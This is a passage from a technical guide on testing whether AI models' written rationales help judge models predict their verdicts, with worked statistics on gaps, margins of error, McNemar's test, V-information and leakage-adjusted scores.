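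None of the four kinds of explanation beat the explanation-free control when averaged over the topics. The researchers scored each prediction by its distance from the producer's actual probability (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is perfect). Without explanations, the averages were 0.10 and 0.08 for the two producers. With explanations, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 and from 0.08 to 0.10. Always predicting each producer's average answer would have scored 0.15 and 0.17, so the control judge had learned a good deal about how the producers would answer from ten examples of their earlier answers alone, even though the scenarios were odd.

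Mills and colleagues also checked whether the judge could use a good explanation, by replacing the producer with a simple formula they had written. The judge's error was 0.54 with no explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of the formula and 0.16 with the exact weights. The judge could therefore use a good explanation, and the producers' explanations were more likely at fault. The two producers were small even for 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and newer models have done better. Explanations from all 18 producers tested by Mayne and colleagues helped their judges. The check is still worth copying, because without it a tester can't tell whether the rationale is useless or the judge is unable to use a good one.

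*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared ways of writing the changed question in a changed-case test. The starting questions were general-knowledge questions with yes/no answers. Three language models each wrote a set of follow-ups, and the researchers made four more sets by fixed kinds of edit:

- changing a quantifier, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
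- replacing the key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car"
- altering an assumption behind the question by means of an if-clause
- adding a relevant fact, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"

The gain depended heavily on the choice of edit. GPT-4.1, the judge, predicted 82.2% of GPT-4's answers to the added-fact questions without an explanation, and GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised that by only 1 point. On the changed-quantifier questions, the baseline was 32.9% and the gain was 23.4 points.

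Without the explanation, the judge's accuracy on questions with changed quantifiers was 32.9%. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions because the judge could say that it couldn't guess, and each such reply counted as an error. The low score therefore doesn't show that changed quantifiers make better test cases. The explanations mostly made GPT-4.1 answer more often, raising the share of questions on which it made a prediction from 39.2% to 66.1%. Its accuracy when it did predict was 83.9% without the explanation and 85.3% with it.

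The same study included 28 human participants, who had to choose yes or no every time. They correctly predicted 82% of the answers to changed-quantifier questions without an explanation and 84% with one. Over all seven sets, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The 2-point gain is a rough figure because the sample was small. A tester can avoid abstentions by requiring a verdict on every case, as the study did with these participants.

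For the appeals, the nearest equivalent to a well-designed hard question is a case in which the rules leave room for judgement. Almost any judge will agree with the producer about whether a form arrived after the deadline, because that only requires comparing two dates. Whether the appellant had a good reason for being late is harder to predict, so the rationale can help the judge more. A tester can sort the appeals into these groups before running any judge and report a baseline for each. Scoring only the cases where the judge's own verdict differs from the producer's would lower the baseline because of how those cases were selected.

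### Choosing and reporting judges

Weak judges often produce large gaps. In the study of follow-up questions, step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points on average when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge and by about 15 when GPT-4.1 was. On follow-ups that GPT-4 had written about its own answers, its explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7% and the stronger one's from 66.0% to 80.9%. The judges ended with almost the same accuracy, so the weaker one gained more only because it had started lower. It started lower partly because, without an explanation, it declined to guess on 43% of the questions, against 23% for GPT-4.1. If both had tossed a coin whenever they declined, the gains would have been roughly 16 and 7 points.

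A weak judge can also hide an explanation's benefit if it can't follow the explanation or loses track of a longer prompt. This may have happened with Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four judges that Poché and colleagues used. They suggest that one could dismiss its results as a failure of the judge. They may be right, but a tester who discards judges after seeing their results can reach almost any conclusion, so testers have to set the standard for an acceptable judge before the test.

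Judges agree more about which producers explain themselves well than about the size of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues compared their five judges' rankings of the 18 producers using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.75. Five unrelated rankings would give about 0.2 on average, and 0.75 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.69 between any two judges' rankings. When the researchers left out one judge at a time and ranked the producers by the average of the other four, W rose to 0.95. Much of that rise was inevitable because any two groups of four have three judges in common. Most of the changes in order were among mid-ranked producers whose scores were too close to separate.

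They also inspected the graphs for favouritism within model families, but ran no formal test. Gemma 3 27B seemed to benefit relatively more from explanations by Gemma producers. The two OpenAI judges showed no such pattern with the GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash seemed to benefit relatively little from the Gemini producers' explanations. Any bias was marginal, in their view, for the purpose of showing that explanations help at all, and averaging over five judges reduced it further, a protection that an auditor with one judge lacks. In a later experiment that depended on finer differences, Mayne and colleagues excluded judges from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

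Using several judges is therefore better than relying on one, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did, but a panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

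where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If five similar judges all find a gap in the appeals, the tester shouldn't treat that as five separate confirmations.

The tester could reasonably pick two or three capable judges from different developers, none related to the producer, and fix the choice before the test. Each judge should first pass a check like the one in ALMANACS. The tester could invent a simple rule for deciding appeals, write rationales that state how it applies to each case, and confirm that the judge predicts the resulting verdicts better with the rationales than without them. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several judges, preferring stronger models, and reporting each judge's results separately. For each judge, the report should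 give the number of matches on each verdict, with and without the rationales, and the number of cases on which the judge gave no usable answer.

Separate results for each judge matter because an average can hide differences between judges. Suppose a second judge in the invented example matches 336 verdicts without the rationales and 360 with them, for a baseline of 84% and a gap of 6 points. The original judge's gap is 10 points, so the average is 8, which describes neither judge. The second judge gains less from the rationales but still matches more verdicts with them (90% against 88%), because its baseline is higher.

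## Computing the gap and its margin of error

The 10-point gap in the invented example is a raw gap, meaning that it takes no account of how high the baseline was. If *a* is the share of verdicts the judge matches with the rationale and *b* is the baseline, then

raw gap = *a* − *b* = 352/400 − 312/400 = 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.10

The normalised gap divides that figure by the largest gap the baseline allows:

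normalised gap = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = 0.10 / 0.22 ≈ 0.45

The control judge missed 88 verdicts, so the rationales could have added at most 88 matches. They added a net 40, or 45% of the possible improvement, which lowered the judge's error rate from 22% to 12%.

The normalised gap is 1 if the rationales let the judge match every verdict and 0 if they make no difference, but it can fall below −1. With a baseline of 78%, rationales that misled the judge about every appeal would give a gap of −0.78/0.22, or about −3.5.

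### When the two measures disagree

Mayne and colleagues introduced the normalised version because a high baseline leaves little room for an absolute gain. Dividing by that room can change which producer scores higher. Suppose a second producer rules on the same 400 invented appeals. The control judge matches 360 of its verdicts, and the judge that sees its rationales matches 382. Its raw gap is 5.5 points, compared with 10 for the first producer. But the control judge missed only 40 of its verdicts, so its normalised gap is 22/40, or 55%, compared with 45% for the first.

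The same thing happens in the results of Mayne and colleagues, which are for changed cases. Six of their 18 producers show the range (95% intervals in brackets):

| Producer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Raw gain, points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 (3.1 to 4.5) | 11.0% (9.1 to 13.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 (7.0 to 8.6) | 30.8% (28.1 to 33.5) |
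| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 (7.3 to 8.8) | 28.4% (26.1 to 30.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 (8.9 to 10.3) | 34.7% (32.3 to 37.2) |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 (9.1 to 10.9) | 32.8% (30.5 to 35.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 (10.1 to 11.7) | 36.5% (34.3 to 39.0) |

GPT-5 nano has a higher raw gain than GPT-5.2 but a lower normalised gain, and the order of the two Gemini models also changes between the measures. In both pairs the intervals overlap on both measures, so the order within each pair is uncertain. Qwen 3 0.6B has the lowest gain of all 18 producers and Gemma 3 4B the highest on both measures. Every producer's intervals lie above zero.

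Those averages cover seven different datasets. Averaged over the producers, the normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the two smallest Qwen 3 models and all four Gemma 3 models had negative gains that chance would not easily explain. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on them (interval −44.9% to −17.4%), although its overall figure was +33.7%. Its explanations helped the judges on questions about patients, employees and bank customers but misled them on the dilemmas about self-driving cars. An auditor whose 400 appeals include several kinds of benefit should expect the gap to vary similarly between them and compute it separately for each kind.

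In a later changed-case test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave judges no help beyond the transcript alone. The five judges ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weak judges but hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the choice of tasks, which seems likely given how much the gain varied between datasets in the earlier study.

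### Baselines close to one

The normalised gap becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 100%, because its denominator, the number of verdicts the baseline misses, becomes very small. One extra match moves the gap by about 1 point when the baseline misses 88 verdicts, but by 12.5 points when it misses 8.

Suppose the control judge matched 392 of the 400 invented appeals, and adding the rationales gained 5 matches and lost 3. The raw gap is 0.5 points, give or take 1.4, so the rationales clearly made little difference in either direction. The normalised gap is 2/8, or 25%, with an interval from roughly −67% to +66%. It is undefined when the baseline is exactly 100%, because the formula then divides by zero.

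A single judge with a high baseline can also distort the average normalised gap. The second judge in the invented example rose from 336 matches to 360, a normalised gap of 24/64, or 37.5%. If a third judge fell from 392 to 388, its normalised gap would be −4/8, or −50%, and the mean of the three normalised gaps would be 11%. But together the three judges would have missed 160 verdicts without the rationales and recovered a net 60 of them with the rationales, which is 37.5%. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the accuracies first and normalising once.

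Normalising also assumes that the judge could in principle match every verdict, which is often impossible in a changed-case test. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer the changed questions many times and found that it sometimes gave different answers to the same question. A judge that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, not 100%. The gain they measured was 35.6%. In the same-case test, the rationale is written for the same verdict the judge has to name, so even an inconsistent producer could write rationales that reveal every verdict.

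Dividing the gap by the control judge's misses also doesn't make two baselines fully comparable. The verdicts a good control judge still misses are probably unusual ones, which may be harder to convey in a rationale than those a weak judge misses. For these reasons, a report should give the raw gap first, with the baseline beside it. Readers can calculate the normalised gap from those two numbers, but can't recover either number from the normalised gap alone.

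### Matches gained and matches lost

A net gain of 40 matches does not mean that the rationales helped with 40 appeals and left the rest alone. To find out what happened, the tester sorts the appeals by whether the judge matched the verdict in each condition:

| Invented figures | Refusals | Allowances | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in both conditions | 264 | 36 | 300 |
| Matched only with the rationale | 18 | 34 | 52 |
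| Matched only without it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Matched in neither | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

With the rationales, the judge gained 52 matches and lost 12. The same totals of 312 and 352 could have come from 40 gains and no losses, or from 88 gains and 48 losses. The raw gap is 10 points in every case, but 48 losses would mean that the rationales led the judge away from the right verdict in almost one appeal in eight, which would matter to an appellant.

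The 12 losses also fall unevenly. Reading the rationale lost 6 of the 270 refusals that the control judge had matched, about 2%, and 6 of the 42 allowances, about 14%. This may be because this producer lists the points against the appellant at length before allowing an appeal. The tester can check by reading the 12 rationales, which takes about an hour and may be more instructive than the statistics.

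*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* divides cases the same way, into improved, unchanged and worsened. Its judge read a model's reasoning on one reading-comprehension question, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. In one worsened case, the second question asked who people thought had killed Tugh Temür. The model answered "El Temür", which the judge had predicted correctly without the explanation. But the model's reasoning on the first question described El Temür poisoning someone else, Kusala. After reading it, the judge predicted that the model would find no answer in the passage. That would have been the better response, but the model didn't follow its own sound reasoning, so the explanation misled the judge.

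Some losses happen by chance. A judge may give different answers to the same prompt, so a few appeals will move in each direction whatever the rationales contain.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their judges predicted wrongly after seeing it. The share of such explanations ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B, but it includes cases that the judges would have got wrong without the explanation. In the invented example, the equivalent count for the single judge is 48 appeals, made up of the 12 losses and the 36 that it matched in neither condition. Only the 12 losses are evidence that a rationale misled the judge.

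### The margin of error

The 400 appeals are a sample, and another 400 from the same producer would give a somewhat different gap. The four counts are enough to estimate how different. Give each appeal a score *d* of +1 if the judge matched it only with the rationale, −1 if only without, and 0 otherwise. The raw gap is the average of these scores, and its margin of error follows from how much they vary:

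- average of *d* = (52 − 12)/400 = 0.10
- variance of *d* = (52 + 12)/400 − 0.10² = 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15
- standard error = √(0.15/400) ≈ 0.0194
- 95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0194 ≈ 0.10 ± 0.038

The gap is therefore 10 points, plus or minus about 3.8, which gives an interval from about 6.2 to 13.8. In the long run, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true gap.

A tester who kept only the two totals would have to treat the conditions as if they came from separate sets of appeals. The standard error of each share is then √(share × (1 − share)/400), and the two combine as follows:

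√(0.88 × 0.12/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/400) ≈ 0.0263

That makes the margin 1.96 × 0.0263, or about 5.2 points. To get down to 3.8 points this way, the tester would need about 740 appeals in each condition instead of 400.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives both formulas and explains why the paired one usually gives a smaller standard error. Some appeals are easier than others for a judge under any prompt, so a sample that happens to contain many easy ones raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other on each appeal removes most of this effect. The benefit depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.47 in the invented example. Miller recommends reporting the correlation because readers can use it with the two separate standard errors to calculate the paired one.

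Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to the variance of one model's score alone, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model with accuracy *p*. Treating the models as independent roughly doubles the estimated variance. The invented figures fit this pattern, since their paired variance of 0.15 lies between the two conditions' separate variances of 0.11 and 0.17. Wang calculates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one.

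Many published results don't allow a paired analysis. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a table of nine language models' scores on 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance. The table gave only overall accuracies, so the analysis had to be unpaired. A paired one might have separated some of those neighbours. Testers who publish the four counts let later readers run the paired analysis.

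The other measures need their own intervals. For the normalised gap of 45%, the standard approximation for a ratio of two paired error rates gives an interval of about 31% to 57%. For the 16-point gap in balanced accuracy, the tester computes the variance separately for refusals and allowances, giving a margin of about 5.8 points, about 1.5 times the plain gap's margin.

The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any of these measures. A program draws 400 appeals at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It recomputes the gap on that set, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The program must draw each appeal together with both of the judge's answers, because drawing the two conditions separately would discard the pairing. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary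 for a simple average, where the formula gives the same answer. It is more useful for the normalised gap, especially when the baseline is high and simple formulas become unreliable.

All these intervals concern appeals the tester hasn't seen. If the 400 were every appeal the producer had ever decided, and the auditor only wanted to know about those, the intervals wouldn't need to allow for the sampling of cases. The remaining uncertainty would come from the judge's inconsistency between runs.

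### McNemar's test

A tester may also want to know whether rationales that made no difference could have produced these counts by luck. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, answers that from the changed cases alone. The 336 appeals with the same result in both conditions drop out. If the rationales had no overall effect, each of the other 64 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 64 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

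(52 − 12)² / (52 + 12) = 1600/64 = 25

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 25 less than once in a million.

When few cases change, the choice of test version matters. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, using 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The exact version, which textbooks recommend for small samples, had an average false-alarm rate of only 2.0%, so it misses many real differences. The version with a common "continuity correction" averaged 1.9%. The plain formula above averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-*p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact *p*-value, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-*p* test for general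 use, accept the plain formula where slightly too many false alarms would do no harm, and advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected versions.

Suppose the tester had begun with a pilot of 40 invented appeals, with 9 gains and 2 losses. The plain formula gives *p* = 0.035, the mid-*p* test 0.039 and the exact test 0.065, so only the first two fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Software selects the test automatically, so the choice can easily go unnoticed. Chandrahas's evalci library uses the exact test below 25 changed cases and the continuity correction above that. Fagerland and colleagues reject both. On the full set of 400 appeals, all the tests agree.

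Each gap tested adds another chance of a false alarm, and three judges with two controls give six gaps. Holm's method, one of the corrections in evalci, sorts the six *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. All six belong in the calculation, including any the tester decides not to publish.

### Repeated cases and several judges

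The formulas so far assume that each appeal is a separate piece of evidence, but often it isn't. One appellant may have filed three appeals on the same facts, or a welfare charity may have sent in fifty letters from one template. If a rationale helps the judge with one, it will probably help with the others too.

The tester can correct for this by treating each group of related appeals as a cluster. To compute Miller's version of the standard error, the tester subtracts the average gap from each appeal's score *d* and adds up the results within each cluster. The tester then squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of appeals. When scores in a cluster move together, their differences from the average add up before being squared, so the standard error grows. If the 400 invented appeals came from 200 people with two appeals each, and the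 judge's result was always the same for both, the test would contain only 200 independent observations, and the margin would rise from 3.8 points to about 5.4.

Real adjustments can be larger. Miller found that allowing for clusters raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. The researchers in that study asked each question in several paraphrases, then bootstrapped by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. A tester can resample whole appellants or templates in the same way.

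Using several judges also creates clusters. If five judges each score 400 appeals, the results file has 2,000 rows, and a program that treats the rows as independent will divide the margin by √5. If the five judges always gave the same answers, the margin would shrink from 3.8 points to 1.7 without any new information. Repeated runs of one judge have the same effect. To avoid this, the tester can average each appeal's scores over the judges or runs and then apply the paired formula to the 400 averages.

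An interval from resampling appeals describes how the gap might differ with other appeals and the same judges, so it doesn't account for the choice of judges. Resampling the judges as well would account for it in principle, but two or even five judges are too few to show how much judges in general vary.

### How many cases a test needs

Before the test, the same reasoning gives the number of cases required. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, meaning that if the true gap is as large as some chosen size, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Miller's formula, with one answer per case in each condition, reduces to

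*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the gap to detect and *D* is the share of cases that the tester expects to change between conditions, in either direction. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. (Strictly, *D* should have *δ*² subtracted from it, but that alters the answers here by less than 2%.)

In the invented example, 64 of the 400 appeals changed, so *D* is 0.16. Detecting a 5-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 500 appeals. Halving the gap quadruples the number of appeals required, so a 2-point gap requires about 3,100. With 400 appeals, the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power is 5.6 points.

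The tester won't know *D* in advance but can estimate it from a pilot. If a cautious judge changed its answers on only 8% of appeals, half as many appeals would be enough. A judge whose answers often vary between runs would require more, because the variation adds changed cases in both directions, which raises *D* without raising the gap.

Comparing two producers takes more appeals than detecting a gap for one. If each producer has ruled on its own appeals, the tester needs about 1,000 appeals per producer to tell a 10-point gap from a 5-point one, because the calculation includes the variance of both gaps. Most neighbouring producers in Mayne and colleagues' table differ by far less than 5 points, and even 7,000 question pairs with five judges weren't enough to separate them.

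### Scoring the judge's probabilities

Counting matches ignores the judge's confidence. Suppose the producer refused an appeal, and the judge gives "refused" a probability of 0.70 from the case alone and 0.95 with the rationale. The judge matches the verdict both times, so the appeal adds nothing to the gap, even though the rationale made the judge much more confident. Many of the 300 appeals that the judge matched in both conditions may be like this.

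Conditional V-information, a measure from *Conditional probing* written *I*(R → V | C) earlier, counts such changes. It includes only the information that a limited class of readers can extract. Ordinary information theory would be useless here because it sets no such limit. If the producer always returns the same verdict on the same case, a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the verdict from the case by simulating the producer, so the rationale would add no information. *Conditional probing* cites the similar example of an encrypted document, which in theory is as informative as the plain text but is useless without the key.

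The V in the name stands for that class of readers. Since V already means the verdict here, call the class J. The uncertainty that remains about the verdict once a reader has the case is

*H*(V | C) = the lowest average of −log₂ *p*(verdict | case) that any reader in J can achieve

and the information that the rationale adds is

*I*(R → V | C) = *H*(V | C) − *H*(V | C, R)

For a single appeal, the gain is the log probability with the rationale minus the log probability without it. In the example this is log₂ 0.95 − log₂ 0.70, or about 0.44 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. A rationale could have added at most 0.51 bits on that appeal, by raising the probability to 1.

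A few invented appeals with two possible verdicts show how differently the scores can behave:

| Probability of the producer's verdict, without and with the rationale | Effect on matches | Change in probability | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.95 | None | +0.25 | +0.44 |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | One gained | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| 0.95 → 0.70 | None | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| 0.70 → 0.001 | One lost | −0.70 | −9.45 |

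Counting matches gives full credit for a change from 0.45 to 0.55 and none for a bigger change from 0.70 to 0.95. With the logarithmic score, one confident mistake, like the one in the last row, cancels 21 gains of 0.44 bits, so a few appeals can determine the average. The plain change in probability avoids both problems and has the same units as the raw gap, but it hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999. A tester who reports bits should also report the median, or set a floor on the probabilities before seeing the results.

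*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced the single-case version of the measure, for inputs in general. It notes that a single case can have a negative score even though the average over all cases cannot, and that a reader can still give the right answer on a case with a negative score, as in the third row. The average cannot be negative because the definition uses the best reader in the class, which can always ignore the extra text. A prompted judge has not been optimised in this way and may be unable to ignore a misleading rationale, so its measured average can fall below zero. A negative average may therefore come from the judge or from the rationales.

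Researchers approximate the definition by training two readers, one on each kind of input. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) replaces the training with two prompts for one model. One prompt contains solved examples with their inputs, and the other contains the same answers with the inputs left blank. This takes much less computation and resembles what testers who prompt a judge already do. The result describes only that judge under that prompt, and another judge could extract more or less from the same rationales.

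### The REV metric

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies conditional V-information to written rationales. The researchers objected that accuracy-based scores can't distinguish a rationale that explains an answer from one that merely restates it, so they used a baseline sentence that already contains the answer. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one copy of a language model, T5 Large, to name the answer from the baseline sentence alone and another to name it from the sentence and the rationale together. The REV score is the log probability that the second copy assigns to the answer minus the log probability that the first assigns to it. The score is positive if the rationale adds relevant information, about zero if it only repeats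 the baseline sentence, and negative if it points to another answer.

REV ranked four sources of rationales for commonsense questions in the same order as human raters did on 230 examples. Rationales written by people scored highest (0.79), just ahead of those from a model given the correct answer (0.78). Rationales from models that had to find the answer scored 0.58 when the model answered before explaining and 0.56 when it explained first. Two accuracy-based scores, from Hase and colleagues and from Wiegreffe and colleagues, reversed the order of the last two sources and were also high for the empty restatements. On a further 250 rationales by GPT-3, these two scores were exactly zero in 56% and 60% of cases, because the rationale didn't change whether the reader's answer was correct.

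REV can't replace the input-only control, however, because its baseline contains the answer. In the appeals example, its control judge would read "On these facts the appeal is refused" and then name the verdict. Any capable judge would already be nearly certain of the verdict, so even an excellent rationale could add little and would score close to zero. The metric can only work with readers that don't make full use of that sentence. Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that the scores change with the type of model they train as the reader. For a reconstruction test, it is better to keep the logarithmic score and use the case alone as the baseline.

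REV also gives a higher score to a rationale that supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so it suits a test of the model's own verdicts. GPT-3 answered 77% of one set of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA answered 59%, but their step-by-step rationales had almost the same average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99.

### When the probabilities are available and reliable

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt makes the judge give its verdict first, the tester can read the probabilities of "allowed" and "refused" directly. This is always possible with a model whose weights are public. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and others return none.

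The verdict may also take more than one token or have several spellings. The tester then has to multiply the token probabilities within each spelling, add the results for spellings that mean the same verdict, and divide by the total for all verdicts so that the verdict probabilities sum to 1. Single-letter answers make this simpler.

Miller recommends using answer probabilities for models that answer without reasoning first, because they remove the randomness of drawing one answer. In his example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, that cuts the variance of a model's average score by two thirds. The method doesn't suit a judge that reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the final word, so that word's probability, often above 0.99, reflects only the reasoning written in that run. For such a judge, the tester can run each prompt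 many times and use the share of runs that end in each verdict. Twenty runs give only steps of 0.05, and a verdict that never appears gets a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this approach works better when the gap is measured as a change in probability than in bits.

Another option is to ask the judge to state a probability in words or figures, as Mills and colleagues did. It is the only option if a service hides the token probabilities and repeated runs cost too much. The stated probability is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the judge is right.

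However the judge's probabilities were obtained, the tester should check them against the results. When the judge gives its answer a probability of about 0.9, that answer should match the producer's verdict about 90% of the time. The tester has to check each condition separately, because a longer prompt can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. If the judge in the invented example had an average confidence of 97% with the rationales but matched only 88% of the verdicts, part of a rise from 0.70 to 0.95 on one appeal would be overconfidence. A tester can correct for this by fitting an adjustment on appeals outside the test set. With only 400 appeals to divide between fitting and testing, the count of matches may be more dependable, even though it ignores part of what the rationales contribute.

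## Gaps that arise because the rationale gives the verdict away

A producer can get the largest possible gap without giving any reasons. Suppose every rationale in the invented example read only "The appeal is refused" or "The appeal is allowed". The judge would match all 400 verdicts. The control judge never sees a rationale, so the baseline would stay at 78% and the gap would be 22 points, compared with 10 for the producer's real rationales. The input-only control therefore does not protect against leakage.

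Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured this on yes/no questions that need several facts to answer. For each question, people had written the relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. Those facts raised a trained judge's accuracy by 13.8 points over the question alone, while the bare sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") raised it by 40.6 points. Adding the facts to that sentence also gave 40.6, so the facts made no difference to the measurement once the answer was stated.

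### The leakage-adjusted score

Hase and colleagues proposed a correction that uses the rationale-only condition to sort the cases:

1. Run the judge on every case in all three conditions.
2. Label a case "leaking" if the judge names the producer's verdict from the rationale alone, and "non-leaking" if it doesn't.
3. Compute the gap separately for each group.
4. Average the two gaps, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

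With *d* again standing for +1 when only the full-rationale judge matches the verdict, −1 when only the input-only judge does, and 0 otherwise, the score is

*G*₁ = (sum of *d* over leaking cases) / *n*₁

*G*₀ = (sum of *d* over non-leaking cases) / *n*₀

leakage-adjusted score = (*G*₁ + *G*₀) / 2

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of cases in the groups. In the invented example, suppose the judge can name 320 of the 400 verdicts from the rationale alone.

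| Invented figures | Leaking | Non-leaking | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Matched from the case alone | 250 | 62 | 312 |
| Matched from the case and rationale | 292 | 60 | 352 |
| Net change | +42 | −2 | +40 |
| Gap | 13.1 points | −2.5 points | 10.0 points |

The score is (13.1 − 2.5)/2, or about 5.3 points, roughly half the raw gap. The raw gap averages the same two figures but weights them by group size, giving 0.8 × 13.1 − 0.2 × 2.5, or about 10 points. The adjustment only cuts the leaking group's weight from 80% to 50%.

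It also widens the margin of error, because half the score now comes from only 80 appeals. If the leaking group gained 47 matches and lost 5, and the other group gained 5 and lost 7, the margin would be about 4.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the raw gap.

### What the original study found

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a small language model, as the judge and trained it on the producer's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation so that they could use one model in all three conditions. Without this step, the judge relied too heavily on explanations and, when given only the question, did worse than a model trained only on questions. That would have lowered the baseline and inflated every gap.

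They compared explanations written by people with those from four kinds of producer, using the sentence-inference and commonsense questions described earlier. Accuracy here is the judge's match rate when it is given both the question and the explanation. Scores are in points, with 95% margins.

| Source of the explanation | Inference: accuracy | Inference: score | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: score |
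|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| One model answers and explains, without using its answer in the explanation | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| One model answers, then explains that answer | 99.97% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| One model explains, a second answers from the explanation | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| One model explains every possible answer, a second chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

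The judge matched 93.7% of the answers from the producer that scored −15.8, almost the same as the 93.9% for the producer that scored 0.6. The low score came from the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the judge. But when the researchers retrained all the models with two other random seeds, the same method scored −5.6 and −4.7. The 1.8-point margin covers only the choice of test questions, so the negative sign is better supported than the size.

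The score also depended on the judge. When RoBERTa-Large was the judge instead, the score for human-written explanations on the inference task fell from 4.3 to −1.1 ± 2.7.

To check the method against human readers, three of the researchers played the judge on 600 items. Their agreement with the model was moderate, with a correlation of 0.53 on whether an explanation leaked and 0.29 on whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. They and the model sorted 468 of the 600 items (78%) the same way. In most of the disagreements, the people spotted a leak that the model missed, but sometimes only the model found one. For example, one question asked where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, and the answer was New York City. The explanation was "kosher restaurant is not in new york city", which if anything points away from the answer. The model still named New York City,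 presumably because the explanation mentioned it, but the human reader did not.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

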